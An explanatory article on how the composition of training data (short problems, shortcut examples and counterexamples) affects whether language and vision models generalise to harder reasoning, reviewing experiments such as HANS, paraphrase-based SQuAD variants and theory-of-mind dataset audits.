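# How dataset composition and shortcut examples affect generalisation to harder reasoning

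## What makes a training example easy, hard or solvable by a shortcut?

Dataset composition refers to the kinds of examples a machine-learning model learns from and their proportions. A dataset meant to teach reasoning, such as solving a mathematics problem or drawing a conclusion from a passage, usually contains some problems that take many steps, some that take few, and some that a model can answer by a shortcut, without reasoning. Researchers study the proportions of these problems, called the training mix, because they affect whether a model can solve harder problems than most of those it trained on.

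A "simple" training problem can be one that needs fewer steps of the right method or one that a wrong method happens to answer correctly. Using the same word for both causes much of the apparent conflict between experimental results. In some experiments a model fails to learn to reason when it sees too many simple problems, and in others it fails when it sees none.

### How a model learns from examples

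A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is a small step size. The loss depends only on the outputs and the right answers, so two methods that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss.

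Training for reasoning usually starts with a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainers supply example inputs and the outputs they want, and gradient descent makes those outputs more probable. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, they supply only problems and a way to check final answers. The model writes its own solutions, a program rewards those that end in the correct answer, and the update makes the rewarded solutions more probable. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets no reward to learn from.

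Researchers then test the model on problems it has not seen. If those problems come from the same source as the training set, the test is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test differs from the training set in some systematic way. For example, its problems may be longer, or a coincidence in the training data may no longer hold.

Training can raise a model's score on new questions from the same dataset while lowering its score on another test of the same skill. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, which contains stories with questions about what the characters believe. Accuracy on new ExploreToM questions rose from 49.5% to 96.4% with supervised fine-tuning, and to 93.2% with reinforcement learning in which the model reasons before it answers. On Hi-ToM, another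 set of belief questions, accuracy fell from 38.5% to 32.5% and 31.3% respectively. Hi-ToM has serious flaws of its own, so the fall doesn't reliably measure lost reasoning, but it does show that what the model learned from ExploreToM did not carry over to Hi-ToM.

The mix is distinct from a curriculum, which is an order of training that presents easier examples before harder ones. The same thousand problems can reach a model shuffled or sorted, and the proportions over the whole run stay the same. (Over any short stretch of a sorted run the model does meet a different mix, so the two are not fully independent in practice.)

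### Shortcuts, shortcut examples and counterexamples

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on many training examples without the intended reasoning, but fails where the coincidence it relies on is absent. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) state the idea generally in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and illustrate it with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use location instead of shape.

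Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within a nested set of rules. Only some possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new i.i.d. data; the others that fit the training data overfit. Shortcuts also work on new i.i.d. data, so only an o.o.d. test distinguishes them from the intended rule. People decide which rule is intended, and they could not have identified it from the star-and-moon pictures alone.

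The same thing happens with text. One example is the question "When was the journal founded?" about the passage "The society behind the journal kept a reading room. The first issue came out in 1884." The passage contains only one date, so a rule that returns any date when the question contains "when" will answer 1884, as will a reader who understands that a journal begins with its first issue. If the first sentence is changed to "The society behind the journal opened a reading room in 1871," the rule has two dates and no basis for choosing between them. Another common shortcut, taking the date from the sentence that shares the most words with the question, gives 1871. A reader has to connect "first issue" with "founded" to know that the answer is 1884.

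The one-date passage is a shortcut example, meaning a training example that a given shortcut answers correctly. The two-date passage is a counterexample, meaning one that the shortcut answers incorrectly or not at all. Both labels depend on which shortcut is being considered. For example, "take the latest date" correctly gets 1884 from the two-date passage, so a counterexample to that rule would have to be a different passage, in which the reading room opened after the journal did.

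It is easy to see why a shortcut pays off during training. Suppose a share p of the passages have one date and the others have two, and the date-finder guesses whenever it finds two. Its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2, which comes to 95% when p is 0.9. Only the last 5% of the answers give gradient descent any reason to move towards understanding the sentence. (Why networks tend to find the simple rule first is a further matter.)

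Real datasets contain such questions. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) cite one that asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, about a text whose only date is November 2014. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built matched pairs of examples with and without a shortcut. For a question about when Luther graduated, the full passage says that he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. They made the shortcut version by deleting the sentence with 1501.

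### Where the concern came from

The worry that a learner may succeed by using a shortcut is older than neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues list the Clever Hans effect as one forerunner, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. They also describe laboratory rats that appeared to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint.

In language research, concern about shortcuts grew out of benchmarks on which models approached or exceeded human performance. In *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) report that models beat the human score on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, but were brittle when conditions changed. Jia and Liang had shown in 2017 that adding a distracting sentence to the passage was enough to make models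 fail.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, examined SNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Their simple word-counting classifier saw only the second sentence but still got 67% right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. It could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the second sentences had habits, such as using "nobody" or "no" in contradictions.

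In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a task in which the model sees a claim and a reason and must pick which of two unstated assumptions links them. BERT, a leading language model of the time, reached 77% in its best run, three points below people without training in the task. When Niven and Kao withheld the claim and the reason, so that BERT saw only the two assumptions, it still reached 71%. One cue was the word "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then built a test set that paired every item with a copy in which the claim was negated and the answer reversed, so that cue words no longer helped predict the answer. BERT's best score on this set was 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

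BERT is small by current standards, but the problem persists with newer training methods. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* includes an audit of eight datasets of questions about beliefs and intentions, which found shortcuts in four of them. Reinforcement learning does not prevent the problem by itself. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) tested it on mathematics problems in which the correct answer always matched the problem's index number. The reward rose sharply during training, but the model failed once the pattern was removed or pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers planted this pattern, so the result shows that such training can pick up a shortcut, but not how often ordinary mathematics data contain one.

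### Few steps and many steps

The number of steps a problem takes is a separate property. Consider a puzzle with two chains of arrows, K→T→D→M→R and P→B→W→G→S. The puzzle lists the eight arrows in scrambled order, names a starting letter, and asks where the path from it ends. The solver follows the arrows from the starting letter until no arrow leaves the current letter. The path from K takes four moves and the path from M takes one, and both end at R.

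A hard example needs many steps of the intended procedure, as the puzzle does when it starts at K. An easy example, such as the puzzle starting at M, needs fewer steps of the same procedure. Some studies instead call a problem hard when models or people often fail it. Starting at M makes the puzzle easier but does not make the obvious shortcut, looking for a letter that no arrow leaves, reliable. Both R and S fit, so the shortcut is right half the time from either start.

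Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyse this task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. They describe a training mix by its "simplicity mass", the probability that the start lies within a given distance of the end of its chain. They also prove, assuming a standard conjecture of complexity theory, that no transformer (the usual architecture of language models) with a fixed number of layers can solve the task perfectly in a single step for every chain length. Solving it perfectly therefore requires following the arrows, whereas the need for intermediate steps is rarely this clear in a reading question.

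However, easy examples are safe only when the training set also contains harder ones. If every training puzzle started one arrow from the end, the rule "move once and answer" would solve all of them but fail on a puzzle that starts at K. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that training only on very simple examples does not carry over to complex ones.

### The two properties together

Crossing the number of steps with the presence of a working shortcut gives four kinds of example.

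| | A shortcut works | The shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Few steps** | The journal question over the passage with one date; the arrow puzzle with only the K chain, starting at M | The journal question over the passage with two dates; the puzzle with both chains, starting at M |
| **Many steps** | The puzzle with only the K chain, starting at K, since R is the one letter that no arrow leaves; a long calculation whose last operation is "× 0" | The puzzle with both chains, starting at K |

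Many of the long problems in the Hi-ToM dataset can be solved by a shortcut. Its questions nest beliefs up to four levels deep, and each level should add a reasoning step. A three-level question asks where Nathan thinks that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are. Zhong and colleagues found that 99% of the questions with three or four levels can be answered correctly without tracking the nested beliefs, by giving the object's location when the outermost character (Nathan in this example) leaves the scene. A model they trained on Hi-ToM scored above 95% on these questions and 89.5% on those with one or two levels, and its written reasoning was incoherent.

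*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses arithmetic problems of the form (a − b) × c, where numbers wrap around at 38 as hours do at 12. When c is 0, the answer is always 0, and when c is 19, the answer can only be 0 or 19. On test problems with values of c like these, the model relied more on skipping the intermediate step of calculating a − b.

### Two meanings of "easy"

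People usually call the examples in both cells of the top row "easy", and the research literature does much the same. Gururangan and colleagues label a test item "Easy" if a classifier that saw only half of it classified it correctly. Sugawara and colleagues likewise define easy questions by simple heuristics, such as whether a system can answer from the first few words of the question. Ran-Milo and colleagues use "simple" to mean short. Sorting problems by how often a model gets them right does not separate the two kinds, because a high score can come from a short problem or from a shortcut in a long one.

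The distinction between short problems and shortcut examples matters because they have opposite effects on learning. Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model, on sets with different shares of shortcut questions. Its score on questions that require understanding a paraphrase was 69% with no shortcut questions in training and 55% when they made up 90% of the set. Ran-Milo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model to solve systems of equations. When trained only on problems of the highest complexity, 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. When trained on an even mix of complexities from 1 to 15, it solved 96.2% of them. The experiments differ in task, model and training method, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable. But the directions of the effects are consistent with the idea that short problems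 give practice in the procedure, while shortcut examples reward skipping it.

Researchers give conflicting advice about "easy" data. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, note that some recommend downplaying easy examples while others recommend emphasising them early in training. They instead ask whether a simple method can solve an example, whatever its difficulty. To test this, they train a deliberately weak network and give less weight to the images it masters. Training loss is little help in identifying shortcut examples. Cao and Liu (2026) point out in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* that these examples lower the loss efficiently, so the usual metrics don't detect them.

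A weak network can also learn examples that contain no shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues therefore expected their method to suppress some images without shortcuts, and Gururangan and colleagues warn of the same problem in text. Many of the items Gururangan and colleagues label "Easy" depend on facts that a model must learn in order to reason about sentences, such as that a dog is an animal.

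## How can an experiment show that the training mix made the difference?

Researchers measure the effect of a training mix by training copies of the same model on different mixes and giving every copy the same test. If the copies score differently, the proportions of the mix may not be the only cause, because one training set might also contain less varied problems, more wrong labels, or less practice in the skill being tested. Experiments differ in how many of these other explanations they rule out.

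### Four kinds of experiment

The most direct approach is to write two versions of each item, one that can be answered with a shortcut and one that can't. Lai and colleagues did this by deleting the sentence with the competing date. Both versions keep the question, the answer and most of the text, so differences in topic or vocabulary are unlikely to explain the result. But the experimenter has to know the shortcut in advance and be able to add or remove it, and the edit may change something else. For example, deleting a sentence also shortens the passage.

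An easier method is to split an existing dataset with a rule that checks whether a shortcut succeeds. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with MNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs. As in SNLI, the task is to judge how the second sentence relates to the first. One shortcut is to answer "follows" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. They found 2,158 training pairs that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 727 counterexamples in the same dataset with what appears to be the same rule, so the group sizes evidently depend on details of how the rule is programmed.

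Tu and colleagues used such a split to test whether the counterexamples matter. They took the pairs in which the second sentence does not follow, ranked them by how many words the two sentences share, and removed those with the most overlap from the training set. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models fell to about chance accuracy on HANS, a test built around this kind of shortcut. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop, which rules out the smaller training set as the cause.

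Splitting examples by a rule doesn't make the groups alike in other respects. Of the 261 counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found, 133 have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get these right with a different shortcut, by answering "contradicts" whenever only the first sentence has a negation.

Researchers who generate problems with a program can set the number of steps directly. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare different orders of training. In one task, each new fact adds a step, so finding how many coins Cal has takes two steps when "Ann has 5 coins, Ben has 3 more than Ann, and Cal has 2 fewer than Ben". The models were trained on problems with one to five steps and tested on problems with six to 18. The same rules of inference solve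 all of these problems, so a lower score on the long ones suggests that the extra steps made them harder, although the longer text could also be a cause. Mordig and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic problems lack the ambiguity and noise of real ones.

The remaining approach is to sort natural problems by estimated difficulty. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared training on easy and hard questions. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it classed problems with two or three steps as easy and those with six to 11 as hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) divided each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty and trained a model on one group at a time. These experiments are the closest to ordinary practice, but they are the least able to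 isolate the effect of difficulty, because harder questions may also cover other topics or have more wrong labels. Training on one group at a time also does not show how a model would perform if trained on a mixture of groups.

### When measures of difficulty disagree

The step count comes from a written solution, and the school grade reflects when people usually learn to answer a question. Other measures come from models. Hase and colleagues used a measure based on loss. They trained models on increasing amounts of data and averaged the probability the models gave to the right answer on a question outside their training data. This is a form of description length, which can also measure how learnable a rule is. The pass rate is simpler. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, its pass rate is 75%. The pass rate is specific to one model and changes as that model trains.

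Item response theory, a method from educational testing, jointly estimates each question's difficulty β and each test-taker's ability θ from the record of who answered which questions correctly. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher.

Kordi and colleagues treated language models as test-takers and used published results from thousands of them, including 5,870 for GSM8K. When every language model has answered every question, the Rasch model gives the same ranking as sorting the questions by the share of language models that got them right. So for sorting data, the method amounts to a pass rate across many models instead of across many attempts by one model.

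These difficulty scores agree poorly with human measures. Kordi and colleagues calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation with the number of steps was 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems. The correlation with answer length was 0.56 in MATH and −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. School grade was barely related to the scores. Counting steps might work badly in MATH because a competition problem can have a short solution that depends on an unusual idea.

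Hase and colleagues also found low correlations among their seven measures of difficulty. But whichever measure they used, Llama-2-70b, the main model they tested, was less accurate on the hard questions than on the easy ones, so each measure seems to capture some part of difficulty. Because the measures agree so little, two studies can both train on "easy" data and use very different questions. Kordi and colleagues suggest this is one reason why earlier studies contradict each other.

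None of these measures detects shortcuts on its own, but a disagreement between two of them can be a clue. For example, if models nearly always solve a problem that has many steps, that is a good reason to look for a shortcut.

### Replacement and addition

Many experiments compare a low share of shortcut examples with a high one. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared shortcut patterns at 10% and 90% strength in tasks that included mathematical reasoning, and found that models often, but not always, did worse at 90%. The meaning of such a drop depends on how the researchers raise the share.

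Suppose a training set has 1,000 shortcut examples and 9,000 counterexamples. A researcher replaces 8,000 of the counterexamples with shortcut examples, which raises the shortcut share from 10% to 90% and leaves 1,000 counterexamples. If the model then reasons worse, the extra shortcut examples may have taught it to use the shortcut. But it was also trained on only a ninth as many problems that require reasoning.

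The alternative is addition. The researcher keeps the same 1,000 counterexamples throughout and adds either 111 or 9,000 shortcut examples.

| Design | Shortcut share | Shortcut examples | Counterexamples | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Replacement | 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Replacement | 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Addition | 10% | 111 | 1,000 | 1,111 |
| Addition | 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

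Both designs use the same set with 90% shortcut examples and change only the set it is compared with. Addition removes the difference in the number of counterexamples but introduces a difference in size. Suppose each update of the model's parameters uses ten examples. Three passes through the larger set take 3,000 updates, while three passes through the smaller one take about 333. The researcher could give the smaller set 3,000 updates as well, but the model would then go through it 27 times and train on counterexamples 27,000 times instead of 3,000. This brings back the ninefold difference in training on counterexamples through repetition. No single comparison can hold everything fixed, so it helps to run one with equal passes and another with equal updates.

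Some experiments on images come close to the addition design, but they remove examples instead of adding them. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether people in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, have blond hair. Few of the blond people are men, so gender works as a shortcut. Large networks trained on all the photographs had an error above 60% on their worst group, even though the training gave rare groups extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues then cut every other group to the size of the smallest, blond men. This left 3.4% of the photographs, and the error on the worst group fell to 15.1%.

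The network had no more blond men to learn from than before, so extra examples of them cannot explain the improvement. Something in the discarded photographs was hurting the network's performance. However, besides shortcut examples, the cut also removed many women without blond hair, who are counterexamples to the same shortcut, and it evened out the numbers of blond and non-blond people.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gain from retraining only the last layer of a network on balanced data. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 36% to 83% in CelebA, and from 63% to 88% in Waterbirds, where the background of a photograph usually matches the kind of bird. Because the earlier layers stayed the same, the network must already have extracted much of the information it needed from the full dataset, and retraining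 changed how it used that information.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also explain when removing shortcut examples should help. They analyse a classifier that draws a straight boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, so only the most extreme examples determine its position. If the data follow a bell curve, the furthest of n examples lies very roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations from the centre, so larger groups extend further (3.7 for 1,000 examples and 4.3 for 9,000). When this difference is large enough compared with the effect of the shortcut feature, the larger groups tilt the boundary so that the classifier relies more on the shortcut, and cutting them to the size of the smaller groups removes the tilt. If the data are spread evenly between fixed limits, extra examples barely extend the range, and removing them makes no difference.

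Removing data can also do harm. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analyses a simple regression model trained on a large group and a small one. Shrinking the large group generally lowered the error on the small group, except when both groups followed the same rule, because then it only discarded useful examples. The regression model is much simpler than a language model, but the exception suggests that removing easy examples, unlike removing shortcut examples, can deprive a model of useful practice.

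Sagawa and colleagues also ran a simulation that kept the counts fixed, with 3,000 examples in total, and varied how noisy the shortcut feature was. As the shortcut became more reliable, large models got worse on the counterexamples, while small models hardly changed. When they replaced some counterexamples with shortcut examples, both large and small models got worse. A plausible explanation is that the small models got worse because they had fewer counterexamples, and the large models got worse both for that reason and because they relied more on the shortcut.

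### Other differences between training sets

The number of counterexamples in a training mix means little without a description of how varied and complex they are. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS, whose sentences come from a small number of templates, and on PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words but often different meanings. With the same number of training examples available, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching about 90% on PAWS. The PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS.

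Wrong labels can make hard examples look less useful than they are, since difficult questions are also difficult to label. Hase and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on Llama-2-70b's internal representations and evaluating it on college-level science and mathematics questions. When 10% of the labels on high-school questions and 20% of those on college questions were wrong, training on the high-school questions gave better results. A researcher who doesn't check the labels could mistake this for an advantage of easy problems.

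Training length matters too. Researchers usually stop when the ordinary test score stops improving, which can underestimate what the model can learn from the rare counterexamples. In the experiments by Tu and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on new MNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. Mordig and colleagues gave every order of training the same number of updates, and Hase and colleagues used 160 examples for both easy and hard data whenever they trained a classifier or updated the model.

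Results also vary with random choices such as the order of the examples. Over five runs, BERT's scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on MNLI but 3.4 points on HANS. If two mixes have the same effect, the difference between one run of each would still have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points on HANS (3.4 × √2). A gap of five points from single runs is therefore weak evidence that the mixes differ. Kordi and colleagues set all their random seeds to 42, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how much the results would vary. But they repeated the experiment with seven models, which gives some reassurance about the general pattern.

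Pretrained models may also have seen the test questions before. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out for their four datasets, so some of the correct answers to hard questions might have been memorised. Testing on newly generated problems avoids most of this risk.

### Why the test needs a different mix

A test with the same mix as the training set rewards the shortcut as much as training did. If 90% of the test questions are shortcut examples, a model that always uses the shortcut and gets every counterexample wrong scores 90%, higher than a model that reasons correctly on 85% of all questions. Testing each model on its own training mix makes the problem worse, because a model that only uses the shortcut would score 10% on a mix with 10% shortcut examples and 90% on a mix with 90%. An experiment therefore has to use the same test for every mix, and it should report accuracy on counterexamples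 separately.

A challenge set is a test with many examples on which a suspected shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues built one, called HANS, to test whether models use three related shortcuts, which they call heuristics.

| Shortcut | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any sentence made from words in the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
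| Accept any unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Accept any complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that a model couldn't reject a sentence for being implausible, such as one about a book reading a student. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each grammatical construction the test requires.

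The four models trained on MNLI included BERT, which got 84% of new MNLI pairs right. On HANS, the models were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but when it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. A model that simply couldn't handle the sentences should score near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so scores this far below chance suggest that the models were applying the shortcuts consistently. People recruited online also found HANS harder than MNLI, but their mistakes don't show the same pattern, since they scored 75% where the second sentence followed from the first and 77% where it did not.

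A low score on HANS could come from the training data or from the model's design. To find out which, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs, built from the same templates as HANS, to the MNLI training set. Most of the models then did very well on HANS, which shows that they were capable of the task. To check whether the models had only memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. BERT did well on several of the missing templates, but it got 0% on passive examples where the second sentence follows from the first. The training set still contained many passive examples where it doesn't follow, so BERT had probably learned to reject passives in general.

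A challenge set can only test the shortcuts its builders thought of. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) tested others, such as a link between casual language and high ratings in beer reviews, and found that larger models were not reliably more robust. Researchers can also use a challenge set to study the mix of examples in a prompt, which doesn't change the model's parameters. *DecodingTrust* (2023) gave GPT models 16 worked examples from HANS in which a shortcut always went with the same answer, then tested them on pairs where that pattern might not hold. Whether the examples misled the models depended on the type of shortcut.

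## What happens as the share of shortcut examples rises?

As shortcut examples fill more of a training set, models generally get worse at questions the shortcut can't answer. Lai and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2021, raising the share from 0% to 90% for two reading-comprehension models that are now old and small. Later experiments cover larger models, logic and arithmetic, but they mostly compare training with and without some regularity in the data, so they give little information about intermediate shares.

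### Two versions of every question

Lai and colleagues built two datasets from SQuAD, in which each question has a challenging version and a matched shortcut version. Only the challenging version requires a model to recognise a paraphrase, meaning the same thing worded differently in the question and the passage.

In the first dataset, QWM-Para, the shortcut is to look only at the question word and answer "who" with a person, "when" with a date and "where" with a place. In one example, the challenging version of the passage reports that Forbes Magazine rated Beyoncé the most powerful female musician, and that she released an album with Lisa. The question is "Who was named the most influential music girl?" (The wording is odd because the researchers made paraphrases by machine-translating sentences into German, then Chinese, then back into English.) Since this version names two people, the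 model has to match the question to the sentence about Forbes that it paraphrases. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, so Beyoncé is the only person named.

In the second dataset, SpM-Para, the shortcut is to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The researchers paraphrased the sentence containing the answer and left the question unchanged. When the question asks who "was rated as the most powerful female musician", the challenging passage says only that Forbes named Beyoncé the most influential music creator. The shortcut passage contains both this sentence and the original one, which nearly repeats the question. The researchers also shuffled the sentences so that a model couldn't rely on two similar sentences being next to each other.

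QWM-Para has 7,072 entries and SpM-Para has 8,514. To check the labels, Lai and colleagues read the shortcut and challenging versions of 20 entries from each dataset. Of these 80 questions, 76 had a correct answer in the passage. The labels were mostly accurate. The shortcut worked for 36 of the 40 shortcut questions, and recognising the paraphrase was necessary for 30 of the 36 answerable challenging questions. The other six could be answered without recognising it.

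### Raising the share from 0% to 90%

Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF, which has 5 million parameters, and a BERT model with 110 million. They set the share of shortcut questions at ten levels from 0% to 90% by switching entries from one version to the other, which kept the training set the same size. They ran each combination five times and tested every model on purely challenging and purely shortcut questions. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares only some of its words with the correct one.

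BiDAF's score on the challenging questions in QWM-Para fell from 69% to 55% over this range, while its score on shortcut questions stayed roughly steady. BERT scored higher overall but also got worse on challenging questions, and both models showed the same trend on SpM-Para. On the question about when Luther graduated, for example, BiDAF trained on challenging questions alone tended to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree" and chose 1506 over 1501. When more than 70% of the training questions were shortcut questions, it still looked for a date but no longer made that connection.

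Even with no shortcut questions in training, both models did much better on the shortcut questions in QWM-Para than on the challenging ones. Lai and colleagues suspected that the models were guessing among the names or dates that fitted the question word. To test this, they replaced the names in the challenging passages with random people, times and places. For example, Forbes might rate "America" the most powerful female musician. Models could no longer find the answer from the question word alone, and those trained only on challenging questions did about equally well on the shortcut and challenging questions. The gap still widened as the shortcut share rose, so such guessing doesn't explain the increase.

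However, each added shortcut question replaced a challenging one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having more shortcut questions from the effect of having fewer challenging ones. At a 90% share, only about 630 of the 6,306 training questions in QWM-Para required understanding the paraphrase. Questions that a model would get wrong if it ignored the paraphrase became scarce, but paraphrases did not, because the shortcut versions contain them too. For example, the question about the "music girl" keeps its odd wording when Lisa is removed from the passage.

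### How quickly a model learns each version

Lai and colleagues also measured how easily BERT learns the two versions. They drew 1,000 pairs from the training set and trained the model on either the shortcut versions or the challenging ones. On QWM-Para, BERT reached an F1 of 90% after 250 updates with the shortcut versions and 350 with the challenging ones.

They then blocked some of the 768 hidden units (the numbers a layer passes on) in BERT's last layer, to limit how much of the network it could use for its answer. BERT reached 91% with 96 units on the shortcut versions but needed 384 on the challenging ones. One question asked where the president of Brazil lives. With 48 units, the model trained on shortcut versions found the only place name in its passage, while the model trained on challenging versions chose the wrong one of the two in its passage. These scores come from the training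 questions, so they measure how easily BERT fits each version, not how well it handles new questions. BERT could also still use all of its earlier layers.

When the training set contains both shortcut and challenging versions of questions, the model learns the shortcut first. Lai and colleagues tracked the gap between scores on shortcut and challenging test questions during training. The gap opened quickly at the start in all eight combinations of model, dataset and share of shortcut examples (10% or 90%).

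With 10% shortcut questions, the gap for BiDAF on QWM-Para peaked at 27 points and then shrank to 24, while the score on challenging questions rose above 60%. With 90%, the score on shortcut questions settled at about 85%, and the score on challenging questions barely changed over the next 800 updates. The researchers guess that the few unsolved questions had too little effect on training for the model to learn another method.

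The other combinations fit this explanation less well. BERT's gap on QWM-Para shrank slightly even with 90% shortcut questions, and its gap on SpM-Para stayed almost flat even with 10%. A low shortcut share doesn't guarantee that a model will catch up on the challenging questions within a normal training run, though the model can still learn some of them late. In one SpM-Para example with a 10% share, BERT answered the shortcut version correctly after 380 updates and the challenging version after 630.

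### Shortcuts in data for larger models

In 2026, Zhong and colleagues trained much larger models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. To audit eight datasets, they first asked a language model to suggest shortcuts based on sample questions. They turned each suggestion into a simple program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if its accuracy was at least 20 percentage points higher than both random guessing and always giving the most common answer. They also checked separately for links between the correct answer and surface features, such as the length of an option.

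Three rules that don't track what any character knows are enough to answer 91% of the questions in ExploreToM, the dataset of stories used for training. The first, for questions about which room something is in, is to name the only room in the story or the one mentioned most prominently. It applies to 58% of the questions and is right 98% of the time. The second, for the other 42%, is to name the last container in the story, which is right 72% of the time. Together these two rules get 87% of all questions right, and a third rule for questions about where an object was at the beginning raises this to 91%.

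The shortcuts in other datasets are just as simple. In ToMi, if the question contains "really" or "now", the answer is nearly always the last container. In FANToM, some questions have two options, one of which says that the text "does not provide" the information. The other option is always correct.

Zhong and colleagues trained models on ExploreToM in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on correct answers without worked reasoning, reinforcement learning in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and reinforcement learning in which it answered directly. For comparison, they applied the same methods to OpenToM, a dataset in which their audit found no shortcuts. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were as follows.

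| Training method | Trained and tested on ExploreToM | Trained on ExploreToM, tested on Hi-ToM | Trained and tested on OpenToM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 62.0% | 43.6% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.8% | 34.2% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, direct answer | 96.1% | 34.0% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, written reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% | 89.1% |

All three methods brought the model close to a perfect score on ExploreToM and made it worse on Hi-ToM. The 3-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern and did about as well as the larger one on ExploreToM. On OpenToM, the larger model was about six points better after either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with written reasoning. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra parameters didn't help on ExploreToM because a simple rule doesn't take much capacity to learn.

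The ranking of the three methods also reversed between the two datasets. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning came last on ExploreToM and first on OpenToM, while the version with direct answers did the opposite. A developer who relied on ExploreToM would therefore choose the method that scored lowest on OpenToM. The ExploreToM ranking is uncertain, though, because only 1.8 points separate the methods there, compared with 10.4 on OpenToM, and each figure is an average of three runs. It is safer to conclude that a dataset full of shortcuts can't be used to tell which method teaches reasoning better, because all of them score close to the maximum.

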